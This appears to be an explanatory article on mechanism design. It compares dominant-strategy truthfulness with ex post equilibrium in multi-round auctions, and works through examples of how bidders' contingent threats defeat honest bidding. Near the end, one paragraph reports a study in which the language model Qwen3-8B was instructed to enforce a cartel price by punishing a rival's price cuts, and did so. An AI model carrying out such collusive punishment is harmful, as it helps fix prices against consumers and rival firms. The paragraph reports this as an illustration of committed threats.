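# Dominant-strategy truthfulness in multi-round auctions, and how bidders' threats defeat it

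## What truthful bidding means when an auction has several rounds

An auction is a procedure for deciding who gets which items and what each winner pays. The seller does not know what the items are worth to the bidders, and the bidders may gain by misstating it, so auction designers look for rules under which a bidder does best by being honest. They have known such rules for a single round of sealed bids since the 1960s. Many auctions instead run over several public rounds, where these rules often fail because a bidder can make later bids depend on what a rival said earlier, and so punish the rival for being honest. Whether honest bidding is still best then depends on what one assumes about the other bidders. Researchers use two different assumptions, often under the same name.

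### One item, one round

The usual model assumes private values, which means that each bidder knows what the items are worth to her and wouldn't change that valuation if she learned what the others know. She tries to maximize her profit, which is her value for the items she wins minus what she pays.

In the sealed second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey described in 1961, every bidder submits one bid for a single item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Alice. Of the other bids, only the highest affects her outcome.

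- If that bid is 7, an honest bid of 10 wins at a price of 7, for a profit of 3. Any other bid above 7 gives exactly the same result, since her own bid does not enter the price. A bid below 7 loses the item and the 3.
- If that bid is 12, an honest bid of 10 loses and her profit is 0. To win she would have to bid above 12 and pay 12, a loss of 2.

The same reasoning applies to any highest rival bid below 10 as to 7, and to any above 10 as to 12. At exactly 10, she makes nothing whether she wins or loses. So no other bid does better than the honest one. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* compares this rule with two more obvious ones. If the highest bidder gets the item for free, everybody exaggerates. If the winner pays her own bid, she makes no profit by bidding honestly, so she bids less than her value, by an amount that depends on her guess about the second-highest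 bid.

The proof assumes that the 7 stays fixed while Alice compares her possible bids. Sealed bids guarantee this, but the rule "the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid" does not mention sealing. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, call their own first statement of the rule careless because of this omission. If the bidders speak in turn and in public, honest bidding is no longer safe for the one who speaks first.

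### Strategies and protocol trees

Computer scientists represent an auction with several rounds as a protocol tree. At each internal node, one bidder sends a message or several send messages simultaneously. The messages determine the next node, and each leaf specifies an allocation and payments. The standard assumption, called the blackboard model, is that every bidder sees every message.

A strategy is a plan for what a bidder says at every node where she might have to speak. As Qiu (2026) explains in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, different messages lead to different nodes, so a plan over nodes is also a plan over histories. A bidder can plan one reply if a rival opens high and another if he opens low. Along with the tree, the designer publishes a recommended strategy for each valuation, which is a list of what a bidder would pay for each possible set of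 items. "Honest play" means following the strategy recommended for one's true valuation.

*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a very small tree. Alice has one of two valuations, L or R, and announces which. Bob hears her and then announces whether his valuation is a or b. The outcomes are four packages, and there are no payments for now.

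```
                     Alice
                  /         \
                L             R
               /               \
             Bob               Bob
            /   \             /   \
           a     b           a     b
          /       \         /       \
       pkg 1    pkg 2    pkg 3    pkg 4
```

If Alice's valuation is L, packages 1 to 4 are worth 10, 7, 8 and 1 to her. If it is R, they are worth 0, 0, 10 and 10. Bob's own values do not matter for the example. What matters is that he speaks at two nodes and has two possible messages at each, which makes four plans. Alice's profit, when her valuation is L, is as follows:

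| Bob's plan | Alice says L (honest) | Alice says R |
|---|---|---|
| a whatever Alice says | 10 | 8 |
| b whatever Alice says | 7 | 1 |
| a after L, b after R | 10 | 1 |
| b after L, a after R | 7 | 8 |

An honest Bob uses one of the top two plans, since his valuation alone fixes his answer. Against either of them Alice should say L. Against the bottom plan she should lie. That plan is a contingent strategy, or threat: its later moves depend on what Alice said, and here they reward her for lying. (With valuation R she is never tempted, because R always brings her 10 and L brings her nothing.)

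### The two definitions

Let $S_i(v_i)$ be the strategy recommended to bidder $i$ when her valuation is $v_i$, and let $u_i(v_i;\, s_i, s_{-i})$ be her profit when she plays $s_i$ and the others play $s_{-i}$.

An auction is **dominant-strategy truthful** if honest play is at least as good as any other play against every possible behaviour of the other bidders, however strange. For every bidder $i$, every $v_i$, every alternative strategy $s_i'$ and *all strategies* $s_{-i}$ of the others,

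$$u_i(v_i;\, S_i(v_i),\, s_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(v_i;\, s_i',\, s_{-i}).$$

Honest play is an **ex post equilibrium** if it is best for each bidder, whatever the others' values, provided the others also play honestly. For every bidder $i$, every $v_i$, every $s_i'$ and *all valuations* $v_{-i}$ of the others,

$$u_i(v_i;\, S_i(v_i),\, S_{-i}(v_{-i})) \;\ge\; u_i(v_i;\, s_i',\, S_{-i}(v_{-i})).$$

Both definitions use the same inequality and let the bidder consider the same range of lies. They differ only in how the other bidders may behave. In the table, ex post equilibrium covers the top two rows and dominance covers all four, so the little auction satisfies ex post equilibrium but not dominance, the stronger definition. Neither definition involves probabilities or requires a bidder to know anything about the others' values, but ex post equilibrium does require her to trust them to follow their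 recommended strategies.

Rubinstein and colleagues call the strategies in the missing rows "bizarre", and in a sense they are, since no valuation would lead Bob to play the bottom one. Nisan proves that such actions are the only thing that separates the two definitions, so without them an ex post equilibrium becomes an equilibrium in dominant strategies. In a one-round auction, where all bidders send a single message at the same time, the auctioneer can remove these actions by refusing any message that no honest bidder would send. This does not work in a tree, because an "action" is now a whole plan, and Bob's threat consists of two ordinary messages. The auctioneer sees only one of two possible records, either "L, then b", which looks like the play of an honest bidder with valuation b, or "R, then a", which looks like that of an honest bidder with valuation a.

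There are two ways to repair the example. The first is to have Alice and Bob speak at the same time, which removes the bottom two rows because Bob can no longer react. This is why, as Rubinstein and colleagues note, the two definitions coincide for one-round auctions. The second is to keep both rounds and change the payments. If the auctioneer pays Alice 2 whenever she ends up with package 2, each 7 in the table becomes a 9, and honesty is best in all four rows. The tree and the allocation stay the same. So neither the rounds alone nor the allocation rule alone determines whether a multi-round auction is dominant-strategy truthful.

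### Which notion a paper means by "truthful"

The abbreviations DSIC (dominant-strategy incentive-compatible), for the stronger notion, and EPIC (ex post incentive-compatible), for the weaker, are unambiguous, but the word "truthful" is used for both. Dobzinski (2018), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, reports that computer scientists usually define it by dominant strategies, but uses it there for ex post equilibrium. Qiu reports that it means ex post equilibrium in work on combinatorial auctions, where bidders compete for sets of items. Dobzinski and colleagues concede in a footnote that some papers should make the distinction more explicit.

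A reader therefore has to check what a paper's definition of truthfulness lets the other bidders vary. The claim is about ex post equilibrium if only their valuations can vary, and about dominance if their strategies can vary too. Some definitions mention only a function from reported valuations to allocations and payments. A proof under such a definition covers the one-round version of the auction, but leaves open what happens when the auctioneer computes the same function over several rounds.

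The term "truthful" is also ambiguous for randomized auctions. A "universally truthful" auction is a lottery over truthful auctions, in whichever sense of "truthful" the paper uses. For example, a universally dominant-strategy truthful auction is a lottery over dominant-strategy truthful auctions.

### VCG payments

The second-price rule has a generalization to many items, named VCG after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest welfare, meaning the total value that the bidders get from the items they receive. Each bidder then pays the loss that her presence causes to the others:

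$$p_i \;=\; \max_{b}\sum_{j\ne i} v_j(b)\;-\;\sum_{j\ne i} v_j(a),$$

where $a$ is the chosen allocation and $b$ ranges over all allocations. With a single item this is the second-price auction, since the winner's presence costs the runner-up the item and costs nobody else anything.

Take a lamp and a desk, with these values:

| | Lamp | Desk | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Bob | 7 | 3 | 9 |

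The best allocation gives Alice the desk and Bob the lamp, for a welfare of 12. Without Alice, Bob would get both items, worth 9 to him, instead of a value of 7, so Alice pays 2 and makes a profit of 3. Without Bob, Alice would get a value of 8 instead of 5, so Bob pays 3 and makes a profit of 4.

Alice's profit is $5-(9-7)=12-9$, the total welfare minus a number that she cannot influence. She therefore wants the auctioneer to maximize welfare using her true values, which he does if she reports them. The charges also form a price list for Alice, set by Bob's valuation: 2 for the desk, 6 for the lamp, and 9 for both. At those prices the desk is her most profitable choice. More generally, by the taxation principle, which Dobzinski builds on, each bidder in any ex post equilibrium in effect faces a price list that depends only on the others' valuations, and she gets a set that is most profitable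 for her at those prices.

Suppose the computation is spread over two rounds, and everyone knows that a pair is never worth more to a bidder than the sum of its parts. In the first round, Alice and Bob announce their values for the single items. With the values in the table, this already settles the allocation, because splitting the items is worth 12, while the pair is worth at most 11 to Alice and 10 to Bob. In the second round, they announce their values for the pair, which the auctioneer needs to calculate the payments. Bob's second answer affects only what Alice pays. He can say anything from 7 to 10 without contradicting himself, which moves her charge from 0 to 3. If he plans to say 10 when she has been honest and 7 when she has claimed 5.5 for the desk, she earns 2 by being honest and 5 by lying.

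Rubinstein and colleagues make the point in general. Any protocol that computes the right allocation and payments and announces them together gives an ex post equilibrium. Dominance does not follow, because a bidder may behave differently in the payment part depending on what a rival did in the allocation part. The use of VCG payments is therefore not enough to show that a multi-round auction is dominant-strategy truthful.

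### The revelation principle and what it costs

The revelation principle gives a general way to restore dominance. Nisan proves a version in which any rule that works in ex post equilibrium can be run as a one-round auction with the same allocation and payments, where honest reporting is a dominant strategy. All bidders report their whole valuations simultaneously, and the auctioneer simulates the original auction, following for each bidder the strategy recommended for the valuation she reported. A bidder who misreports gets what she would have got in the original auction by playing the strategy meant for another valuation. Ex post equilibrium already makes that unprofitable when the others play recommended strategies, and here they can't play anything else because they only submit reports. In the lamp-and-desk example, Bob would have to write down his 9 or his 10 before hearing anything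 from Alice.

This construction can require a great deal of communication, because a valuation over $m$ items has an entry for every set of items, about $2^m$ of them. For 20 items that is more than a million numbers per bidder, and for 50 items more than $10^{15}$. Dobzinski and colleagues point out that the construction works well when each bidder's private information is short, such as a single number. When it is long, the communication (the number of bits the bidders send in the worst case) can be exponentially larger than in the original auction.

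Multi-round auctions are attractive because bidders have to answer only the questions that earlier answers leave open. Dobzinski and colleagues give an example with two bidders and $m$ identical units, where each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. In the best split, neither bidder values an extra unit more than the other values his last one. The auctioneer can find that split by repeated halving. He starts from the middle split, asks one bidder what the next unit would add and the other what he would lose by giving it up, and then searches the half that gives more units to whoever values that unit more. With a million units this takes about 20 steps, so the bidders report about forty numbers instead of two million, plus a few more for the VCG payments. Honest answers form an ex post equilibrium but are not dominant, and Dobzinski and colleagues prove in the same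 paper that no auction with dominant strategies can find the best split with nearly so little communication.

### Kinds of valuation

The valuations the designer allows affect how long a valuation takes to describe and how easily the bidders can find a good allocation. The literature uses a sequence of classes of valuations, each contained in the next. Dobzinski and Qiu both assume throughout that adding items to a set never lowers its value.

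| Class | Definition | Example that the class above excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | a set is worth the sum of its items' separate values | |
| Gross substitutes | raising the price of some items never lowers demand for the others | either of two items is worth 1, and so are both together |
| Submodular | an item adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it | three items worth 10, 10 and 20, with the total capped at 20 |
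| XOS | the value of a set is the highest that any of several additive valuations gives it | the better of two uses: items A and B at 2 each, or item C at 3 |
| Subadditive | two sets together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values | any one or two of three items are worth 1, all three are worth 2 |
| General | no further restriction | a left and a right glove, worth 0 apart and 1 together |

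The gross-substitutes condition is the least obvious of these, and the capped example shows how a valuation can violate it. At prices of 4, 4 and 9, the bidder buys the two small items for a profit of 12. If the price of one small item rises to 6, she switches to the large item alone, dropping the other small item even though its price has not changed.

Any claim that an auction is truthful is relative to one of these classes. Dobzinski warns that procedures tailored to gross substitutes lose their truthfulness on richer classes, where a bidder has more ways to deviate. For additive valuations, the revelation principle gives a practical one-round auction, since a bidder reports only $m$ numbers and the auctioneer can run a separate sealed second-price auction for each item. For gross substitutes, the next class up, one round is no longer practical, because the number of valuations is doubly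 exponential in $m$ and describing one takes exponentially many bits. Honest bidders communicating over several rounds can still find the best allocation with a number of bits polynomial in $m$.

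## How to test a multi-round auction for threats

Honest bidding in a multi-round auction can fail in two ways. It may do worse than another plan even when every rival is honest, or only when a rival reacts to what the bidder said. It helps to test for these failures separately, because a bidder who gains by lying to honest rivals faces the wrong prices, while changing the order in which bidders speak sometimes removes a threat. The equilibrium check comes first and establishes whether honest play is an ex post equilibrium. An auction that fails this check cannot be dominant-strategy truthful, because dominance must hold against all rivals, including honest ones. An auction that passes goes on to the threat check, in which rivals may follow any plan.

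### The equilibrium check

Suppose a seller holds two sealed second-price auctions in a row, one item in each, and announces the first winner before the second auction. Alice values each item at 5 and both at 10. Bob values one item at 4 and has no use for a second. Bidding honestly means bidding, in each auction, the value the item would add to what the bidder already owns. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2011) uses these numbers to show why Alice would rather not bid honestly.

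| Alice's first bid | First sale | Second sale | Alice's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (honest) | Alice wins and pays 4 | Bob bids 4, Alice wins and pays 4 | 2 |
| 0 | Bob wins and pays 0 | Bob bids 0, Alice wins and pays 0 | 5 |

Bob's second bid depends on the first sale, but he isn't threatening anyone. He drops out because he already has the item he wanted, as an honest bidder should.

The taxation principle gives a general way to run this check. The tester fixes the other bidders' valuations, assumes they bid honestly, and lists every set the bidder can get by any sequence of messages, along with the lowest price at which she can get it. Honest play passes if it always gets her a most profitable entry on the list. Against an honest Bob, Alice can get the first item for 4, the second for nothing, or both for 8. The second item alone is the most profitable for her, but honest bidding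 gets her both.

To work out what to bid instead, Alice has to account for the second sale. If she wins the first item, she gets 5 now and a profit of 1 later, for a total of 6 before she pays for the first item. If Bob wins it, she gets 5 later. So she should pay at most 1 for the first item. *Option Values in Sequential Auctions with Time-Varying Valuations* (Ban and Lavi, 2021) develops this idea for bidders who want one item each and whose values change from round to round. A bidder's option value is her current value minus the profit she would make in the remaining rounds if she sat out the current one. In the paper's simplest example, one bidder values the item at 2 in the first round and 6 in the second, and his rival values it at 1 and 4. If both bid their values, he wins the first round, pays 1 and makes a profit of 1. If he sits out, his rival takes the first item and he gets the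 second for free, for a profit of 6. His option value in the first round is $2-6=-4$, so he should not bid in that round.

But Alice needs to know Bob's valuation to make this calculation. If Bob also wanted a second item at 4, sitting out would earn her only 1, and she should be ready to pay up to 5 for the first. Bob opens with 4 in both cases, so no opening bid of hers is best in both. As long as he opens that way, the designer cannot fix the sales by recommending a different strategy to Alice, because a recommendation can depend only on her own valuation.

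Ban and Lavi therefore assume that the bidders know one another's values. The calculation is still circular, because a bidder's option value depends on who would win the round without her, which in turn depends on the others' option values. They resolve this by guessing the two highest bidders in every round, computing the bids that follow, and discarding any guess that those bids contradict. For some valuations no guess survives, but each one that does gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no bidder can gain by changing her plan at any point of the auction. This equilibrium may be inefficient. In one example with three bidders and three rounds, the only equilibrium of this kind has a welfare of 14, although 18 is possible.

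If every bidder's valuation is additive, the two sales do pass the equilibrium check. An honest Bob then bids the same amount for the second item no matter who won the first, so each sale works like a separate second-price auction. The case where Bob is not honest still has to be tested.

### The threat check

The simplest case is a serial second-price auction for one item, in which bidders publicly announce their bids one after the other. This auction passes the equilibrium check, since honest bidders bid their values whatever they have heard. Dobzinski and colleagues show that truthful bidding is still not a dominant strategy. In their example, every later bidder bids 9 if player 1 bids 10, and 0 otherwise. If the item is worth 10 to player 1, she makes a profit of 1 by bidding 10 and a profit of 10 by bidding 11.

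Bidders could easily fall into a plan like this, even though it looks arbitrary. Apt and Markakis (2008), in *Optimal Strategies in Sequential Bidding*, consider later bidders who bid truthfully if they can still win and otherwise bid one less than the highest bid so far. Suppose the item is worth 2 to the first bidder and nothing to the others. If she bids 2, the next bidder bids 1, and she makes a profit of 1. If she bids 1 instead, the others bid 0, and she makes a profit of 2.

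From this example Apt and Markakis prove that only the last bidder has a dominant strategy, honest or not. When an earlier bidder's value exceeds every bid so far, a dominant strategy must bid exactly that value, because a later rival who ignores earlier bids might bid just below it or just above it. In the example this means bidding 2, but bidding 1 does better. Apt and Markakis extend the result to a family of auctions that return part of the revenue to the bidders. The last bidder has many dominant strategies, since she only has to outbid the others when her value is higher than all their bids, and stay at or below the highest of them when it is not.

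So a last bidder who is going to lose can choose her bid freely, and her choice may change the winner's price. Economists call a rule bossy if a participant can change her report in a way that affects someone else's payoff but not her own. Schummer and Velez (2019), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, attribute the failure of the serial auction to this property. They imagine a last bidder who bids honestly unless an earlier bid exceeds her value, in which case she "gives up" and bids zero. If every later bidder does this, the first bidder can make an extremely high bid and win the item for free, even when someone else values it more.

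Schummer and Velez find that non-bossy rules are safe to run in sequence when the participants know one another's preferences and play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since everyone then gets the same payoff as under honesty. With private information this can fail. In their example, four people share 4 units of a divisible good and announce their ideal amounts in turn. If they ask for more than 4 units in total, everyone gets the same share, except that anyone who asked for less than that share gets what they asked for. The first person's ideal is 3, the second's is 1, and the others want nothing, so honest announcements would give everyone their ideal. But the second person, on hearing 3, wrongly infers that the people after her will ask for 2 each. She would then get 1 unit whether she asked for 1 or 2, so she sees no harm in asking for 2. The first person ends up with 2 instead of 3, and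 would have done better by announcing 2.5.

The second person also loses here, since she gets twice what she wanted, but this makes no difference to a test of dominance. A designer can check for bossiness to learn whether a rival can react without hurting himself, but dominance also covers reactions that do hurt him.

A rival has more ways to threaten a bidder when there are several sales. Suppose Alice values each of two items at 10 and both together at 20. Bob bids 5 in the first sale. In the second, he bids 100 if Alice won the first and 0 if she lost it.

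| Alice's plan | First sale | Second sale | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid 10, then 10 (honest) | wins, pays 5 | loses to the bid of 100 | 5 |
| Bid 0, then 10 | loses | wins, pays 0 | 10 |

Paes Leme and colleagues show that sequential second-price auctions with additive bidders can behave very differently from independent auctions. Their example is an equilibrium among three bidders. Suppose there are 100 items, and each of the first 98 is worth 1 to bidder 1, slightly less than 1 to bidder 2, and almost nothing to bidder 3. Honest bidding would leave everyone with hardly any profit, because the two highest values for each item are so close. In the equilibrium, bidders 1 and 2 let bidder 3 have all 98 items, and then each gets one of the last two items, worth 1 to them, for free. If anyone deviates, all three bid honestly for the rest of the auction, so bidders 1 and 2 no longer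 get an item for free. Welfare in this equilibrium is little more than 2 instead of 100. The punishment consists entirely of honest bids, so an auctioneer could not prevent it by banning unreasonable ones.

### The worst of honesty against the best of deviating

All these threats are built the same way. Bids of 10 and 11 lead to separate parts of the game tree, so a rival can plan to be as hostile as possible after one bid and as generous as possible after the other, and this gives an exact test for threats.

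Take a bidder $i$ with valuation $v_i$, and compare honest play with a deviation, holding her rivals' strategies fixed. Play passes through the same nodes under both plans until her messages first differ. Let $x$ be the node where this happens, $z$ her honest message there, and $z'$ her message under the deviation. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (2024) calls $x$ an earliest point of departure. If other bidders also send messages at $x$, those messages $z_{-i}$ are the same in both cases, because the rivals have not yet seen her deviate.

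Now define two numbers. Let $\underline{h}(x,z_{-i})$ be the lowest profit that she can end up with if she sends $z$ and stays honest, whatever the rivals do afterwards. Let $\overline{d}(x,z',z_{-i})$ be the highest profit that she can end up with after sending $z'$, if the rivals do whatever suits her best and she does too. Honest play is dominant for her if and only if

$$\underline{h}(x,z_{-i})\;\ge\;\overline{d}(x,z',z_{-i})$$

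at every node $x$ that her honest play can reach, for all messages $z_{-i}$ of the others there and every alternative $z'$.

The inequality is necessary. Suppose it fails at some $x$. Let the rivals steer play to $x$, send $z_{-i}$, and then follow the continuation that is worst for her after $z$ and best for her after $z'$. This is a legitimate plan, and she gains by sending $z'$. The inequality is also sufficient. Suppose it holds everywhere, and take any plans of the rivals and any deviation. If the deviation never departs from honest play, it leads to the same leaf as honesty. If it departs at $x$, honesty gives her at least $\underline{h}$ and the deviation gives her at most $\overline{d}$.

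Here are the two numbers for several of the auctions discussed so far. In the small tree, Alice announces L or R, and then Bob announces a or b.

| Auction and bidder | Others' messages at the node | Worst of honesty | Best of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price, value 10 | Bob bids 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Serial second-price, value 10, bids first | none | 0 | 10 |
| Two sales, items worth 10 each, first sale | Bob bids 5 | 5 | 15 |
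| Small tree, valuation L | none | 7 | 8 |
| Small tree with a payment of 2 for package 2 | none | 9 | 8 |

In the two sales, Alice's best deviation is to bid 11 rather than lose on purpose. Bob can bid 100 in the second sale if she bids 10 in the first, and bid 0 if she bids 11, so bidding 11 gets her both items for 5. This threat requires Bob to see her actual bid, whereas the threat that made her lose on purpose only required him to know who won.

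The first row shows why the others' simultaneous messages must stay fixed. If Bob's bid could vary between the two sides of the comparison, the worst result of an honest bid of 10 would be 0 (when Bob bids 12), and the best result of bidding 9 would be 10 (when Bob bids 0). The ordinary sealed auction would then fail the test. Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proves that if all messages are public and exactly one bidder speaks at each node, dominance is equivalent to a property called obvious strategy-proofness, which also compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of deviating. Ron notes that the equivalence fails when bidders speak at the same time, for the reason just given.

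Whether an auction passes the test also depends on the range of possible values. To illustrate protocol trees, Ron draws a serial second-price auction with two bidders whose values are 1 or 2, where the second speaker wins ties. This auction passes because a first bidder with value 2 makes 0 or 1 by being honest and always makes 0 by saying 1, while a first bidder with value 1 cannot profit whatever she says. If 3 is also a possible value, the auction fails, because a first bidder with value 3 may make 0 by being honest and 2 by saying 2.

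Qiu describes two ways an auction can withstand a contingent strategy. It can guarantee the honest bidder a good outcome even against a hostile continuation, as the payment of 2 does in the small tree. Or it can make Bob commit before he learns what Alice said.

Dobzinski and colleagues construct a two-round auction that works because both bidders commit at the same time. Alice can win items only from one half of the stock, and Bob only from the other. In the first round, each simultaneously announces their value for one particular item in the other's half, and that number determines which pair of items the other bidder is offered. In the second round, each bidder takes the better item of their pair. Alice's number affects only Bob's pair, and Bob has already fixed hers by the time he hears it. So for any given number from Bob, the worst Alice can do by being honest equals the best she can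 do by deviating. If the bidders announced their numbers in turn, the second could offer a good pair after one number and a bad pair after another, and honesty would no longer be a dominant strategy.

### One outcome, one price

Large trees can have too many nodes to compare one by one. Dobzinski and colleagues prove a lemma that often makes a threat much faster to find. They first prune the tree, removing every message that no honest bidder would send and every node at which nobody's message depends on her valuation. Pruning keeps dominant strategies dominant and adds no communication. Honest bidders with suitable valuations can reach any leaf that remains.

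**Lemma.** Take a pruned, dominant-strategy truthful auction, and fix a bidder, a node, and the other bidders' messages at that node. If the bidder can end up with a set $S$ after each of two different messages of her own, then she pays the same price for $S$ in every outcome after that point where she gets it.

**Proof.** Suppose she gets $S$ at price $p$ at some leaf below her message $z$, and at price $p'$ at some leaf below her message $z'$. Honest play reaches the first leaf when her valuation is $v$ and her rivals' valuations are $w$, and the second when these are $v'$ and $w'$. Let the rivals play as $w$ prescribes up to the node, which along this path is also what $w'$ prescribes. After $z$ they continue as $w$ prescribes, and after $z'$ as $w'$ prescribes.

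Against this plan, a bidder with valuation $v$ makes $v(S)-p$ by being honest and $v(S)-p'$ by imitating $v'$. Since honesty is dominant, $p\le p'$. A bidder with valuation $v'$ makes $v'(S)-p'$ by being honest and $v'(S)-p$ by imitating $v$, so $p'\le p$. The two prices are therefore equal. If $S$ occurs at two leaves below the same message, both have the same price as the leaf below the other message, and so the same price as each other. ∎

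The VCG auction for a lamp and a desk, with its payment questions in the second round, violates the lemma. Alice gets the desk whether she first claims to value it at 5 or 5.5, and Bob's second answer can then set her payment anywhere from 0 to 3. Because she can get the same set at several prices after either message, the auction is not dominant-strategy truthful. This test doesn't require calculating her profits. Similarly, in the serial auction, the item costs 9 after a bid of 10 in one continuation and 0 after a bid of 11 in another.

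The lemma can only prove that an auction fails. In the small tree without payments, no package occurs twice, so there are no prices to compare, yet the auction fails because 7 is less than 8. A package can also have many prices without violating the lemma if the bidder can reach it through only one of her messages. For example, in an ascending auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left, a bidder can get the item only by staying in, and what she pays depends on when the others leave.

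### A checklist

1. Draw the tree as it will run, including who hears what and what happens after a message that no honest bidder would send. Then see whether anyone can face more than one situation. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) defines a static mechanism as one in which every strategic player has exactly one situation, and a dynamic mechanism as one in which somebody has more. The serial auction is dynamic even though each bidder speaks only once, because the second bidder faces a different situation after each possible first bid. A static auction needs only the equilibrium check, provided that the auctioneer refuses messages that no honest bidder would send.
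2. Run the equilibrium check. For each bidder and each combination of the others' valuations, list the reachable sets with their lowest prices and see whether honest play gets the best of them. Include plans that answer one round as if the bidder had one valuation and the next round as if she had another.
3. Look for a node where a bidder can reach the same set through two different messages at different prices, while the others' messages at that node stay the same. In a pruned tree, a single case is enough to reject the auction.
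4. If there is none, compare $\underline{h}$ with $\overline{d}$. In a finite tree one can work upwards from the leaves, recording the lowest profit of honest play and the highest profit of any play below each node. Nodes that the bidder can reach only by having lied earlier do not matter for her.
5. If the test used a pruned tree, make sure that the auctioneer really refuses the messages that the pruning removed. A rival can make threats with any message that the rules allow. An unpruned auction may therefore fail although its pruned version passes.

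### Mistakes in proofs

Honest bidding is dominant in a single second-price auction, but that doesn't prove it is dominant in a sequence of them. The most common false proof makes this inference by checking each round separately, which treats Bob's second bid as fixed while Alice compares her possible first bids. To test for dominance, we should hold Bob's plan fixed instead, and his plan may make his second bid depend on her first. The round-by-round argument is valid for the last round, because no later bids can respond to it.

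It is also a mistake to cite the revelation principle in support of the original multi-round auction, because the principle guarantees truthfulness only in the one-round version. For example, the serial and sealed second-price auctions compute the same function from valuations to outcomes, but only the sealed one passes the threat check.

Some proofs restrict the strategies that rivals can use. Apt and Markakis show that honest bidding in the serial auction is "optimal", meaning a best response whenever the later bidders ignore earlier bids. That is true, but the condition excludes every threat. Ban and Lavi allow only strategies that depend on the remaining rounds and bidders, not on how play reached that point, and they say that this excludes punishment. Both papers state the restriction explicitly. In less careful papers, it may be hidden in the definition of a strategy, for instance by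 defining a strategy as a single number per round.

Assuming that the rivals are rational does not make the serial auction safe for honest bidders. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the last bidder, but so is bidding one less than the highest bid whenever she cannot win, so the bidder before her cannot rely on her to be honest. Apt and Markakis prove that, as a result, no earlier bidder has a strategy that is best against every rational choice of the bidders after her.

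## Whether bidders carry out threats, and which standard to ask for

An auction can fail the threat check because of a hostile plan that no rival is likely to follow. A designer may reasonably wonder whether such plans matter in practice, because an ex post equilibrium is often far easier to achieve, as with the halving procedure for identical units.

### Threats that hurt the one who makes them

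In the two sales of the last section, Bob threatened to bid 100 for the second item if Alice won the first. Suppose the second item is worth 5 to him. If Alice bids her value of 10, he wins at a price of 10 and loses 5. The first sale is already over by then, so he has no reason to carry out the threat. If Alice thinks Bob is sensible, she can ignore it.

Subgame perfection makes this argument precise. It requires that no bidder can gain by changing her plan at any point in the auction, including points that play never reaches when everyone follows the plan. A threat meets this standard only if the rival would still want to carry it out when the time came.

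Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, show how many equilibria can disappear when threats must be credible. In their model, two bidders with identical values, known to both, compete for an even number of identical units. The price rises in steps from zero, and at each price both bidders state how many units they want. Under an activity rule, neither may ask for more units than before. The auction ends at the current price once the bidders' combined demand no longer exceeds the supply. If threats need not be credible, any division of the units at any price that causes nobody a loss can be an equilibrium, because each bidder can ask for every unit until the auction reaches that price. Subgame perfection, which requires threats to be credible, leaves only the equal split at a price of zero or one step above it, provided the steps are small enough.

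Suppose there are four units, and each bidder values the first at 10, the second at 8, the third at 4 and the fourth at 2. The price rises in steps of 0.5. Bob demands that Alice settle for one unit at a price of zero, and threatens to keep asking for three if she refuses. If she gives in, she earns 10 and he earns 22. If she keeps asking for two, Bob can end the sale at 0.5 by asking for two himself, for a profit of 17. He can be sure of this because the activity rule prevents Alice from raising her demand again. If he keeps asking for three and she does not give in early, her second unit is worth buying until the price reaches 8. At that price, his three units cost 24 and are worth 22.

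This is a good argument for ex post equilibrium. Rivals who only want to make money will often have no reason to follow the strange plans that dominance guards against. Dobzinski and colleagues describe the weaker notion as one that rules out "unreasonable" strategies. But the calculation relies on Alice knowing Bob's values. If she doesn't know what the second item is worth to him, she can't tell whether a bid of 100 would cost him anything.

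### Threats that cost nothing

Many punishments cost the bidder who carries them out nothing. The threat in the serial second-price auction is subgame perfect, because a last speaker who is going to lose anyway has no reason to prefer one losing bid to another. The same is true of Bob's second answer in the VCG auction for the lamp and the desk, and of any VCG auction that fixes the allocation before collecting the information needed to set the payments.

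In the two sales, Bob can also punish Alice for winning the first item by bidding 9 for the second instead of 100. He loses to her bid of 10, so the punishment costs him nothing, but it cuts her profit on the second item from 10 to 1. If she lets him have the first item, he bids 0 for the second. Alice then earns $5+1=6$ by bidding honestly and 10 by losing the first sale on purpose, while Bob gains 5 if she gives in. His plan is subgame perfect as long as he knows that she will bid 10. If she bid 7 instead, he would win and pay 7 for an item worth 5 to him.

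Grimm and colleagues also use a stricter requirement, trembling-hand perfection, under which a plan must still be sensible if the other bidder might make a small mistake. This requirement rules out Bob's bid of 9, because in a sealed sale a bid above his value can only hurt him. It does not rule out the threat in the serial auction, where the last speaker has already heard every other bid.

To dismiss a threat as not credible, then, Alice has to believe that Bob is rational, that he cares only about his own profit, and that the punishment would cost him something. Klemperer (2002) questions the second belief in discussing Germany's sale of third-generation mobile licences in 2000. One of his explanations for the puzzling bids is that companies were trying to do well relative to their rivals, in which case hurting a rival is worth some lost profit.

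Bob may also have committed himself to his threat in advance, for example by leaving the bidding to a program with fixed instructions. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tried this with the language model Qwen3-8B in a game where two firms repeatedly set prices. They told it to charge the monopoly price and to respond to any price cut by charging the competitive price for a period. The model did so, and the rival that cut its price lost money.

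Dominance requires none of these beliefs, so it also protects Alice against a Bob who is spiteful, confused or bound by orders.

### Punishment across a series of auctions

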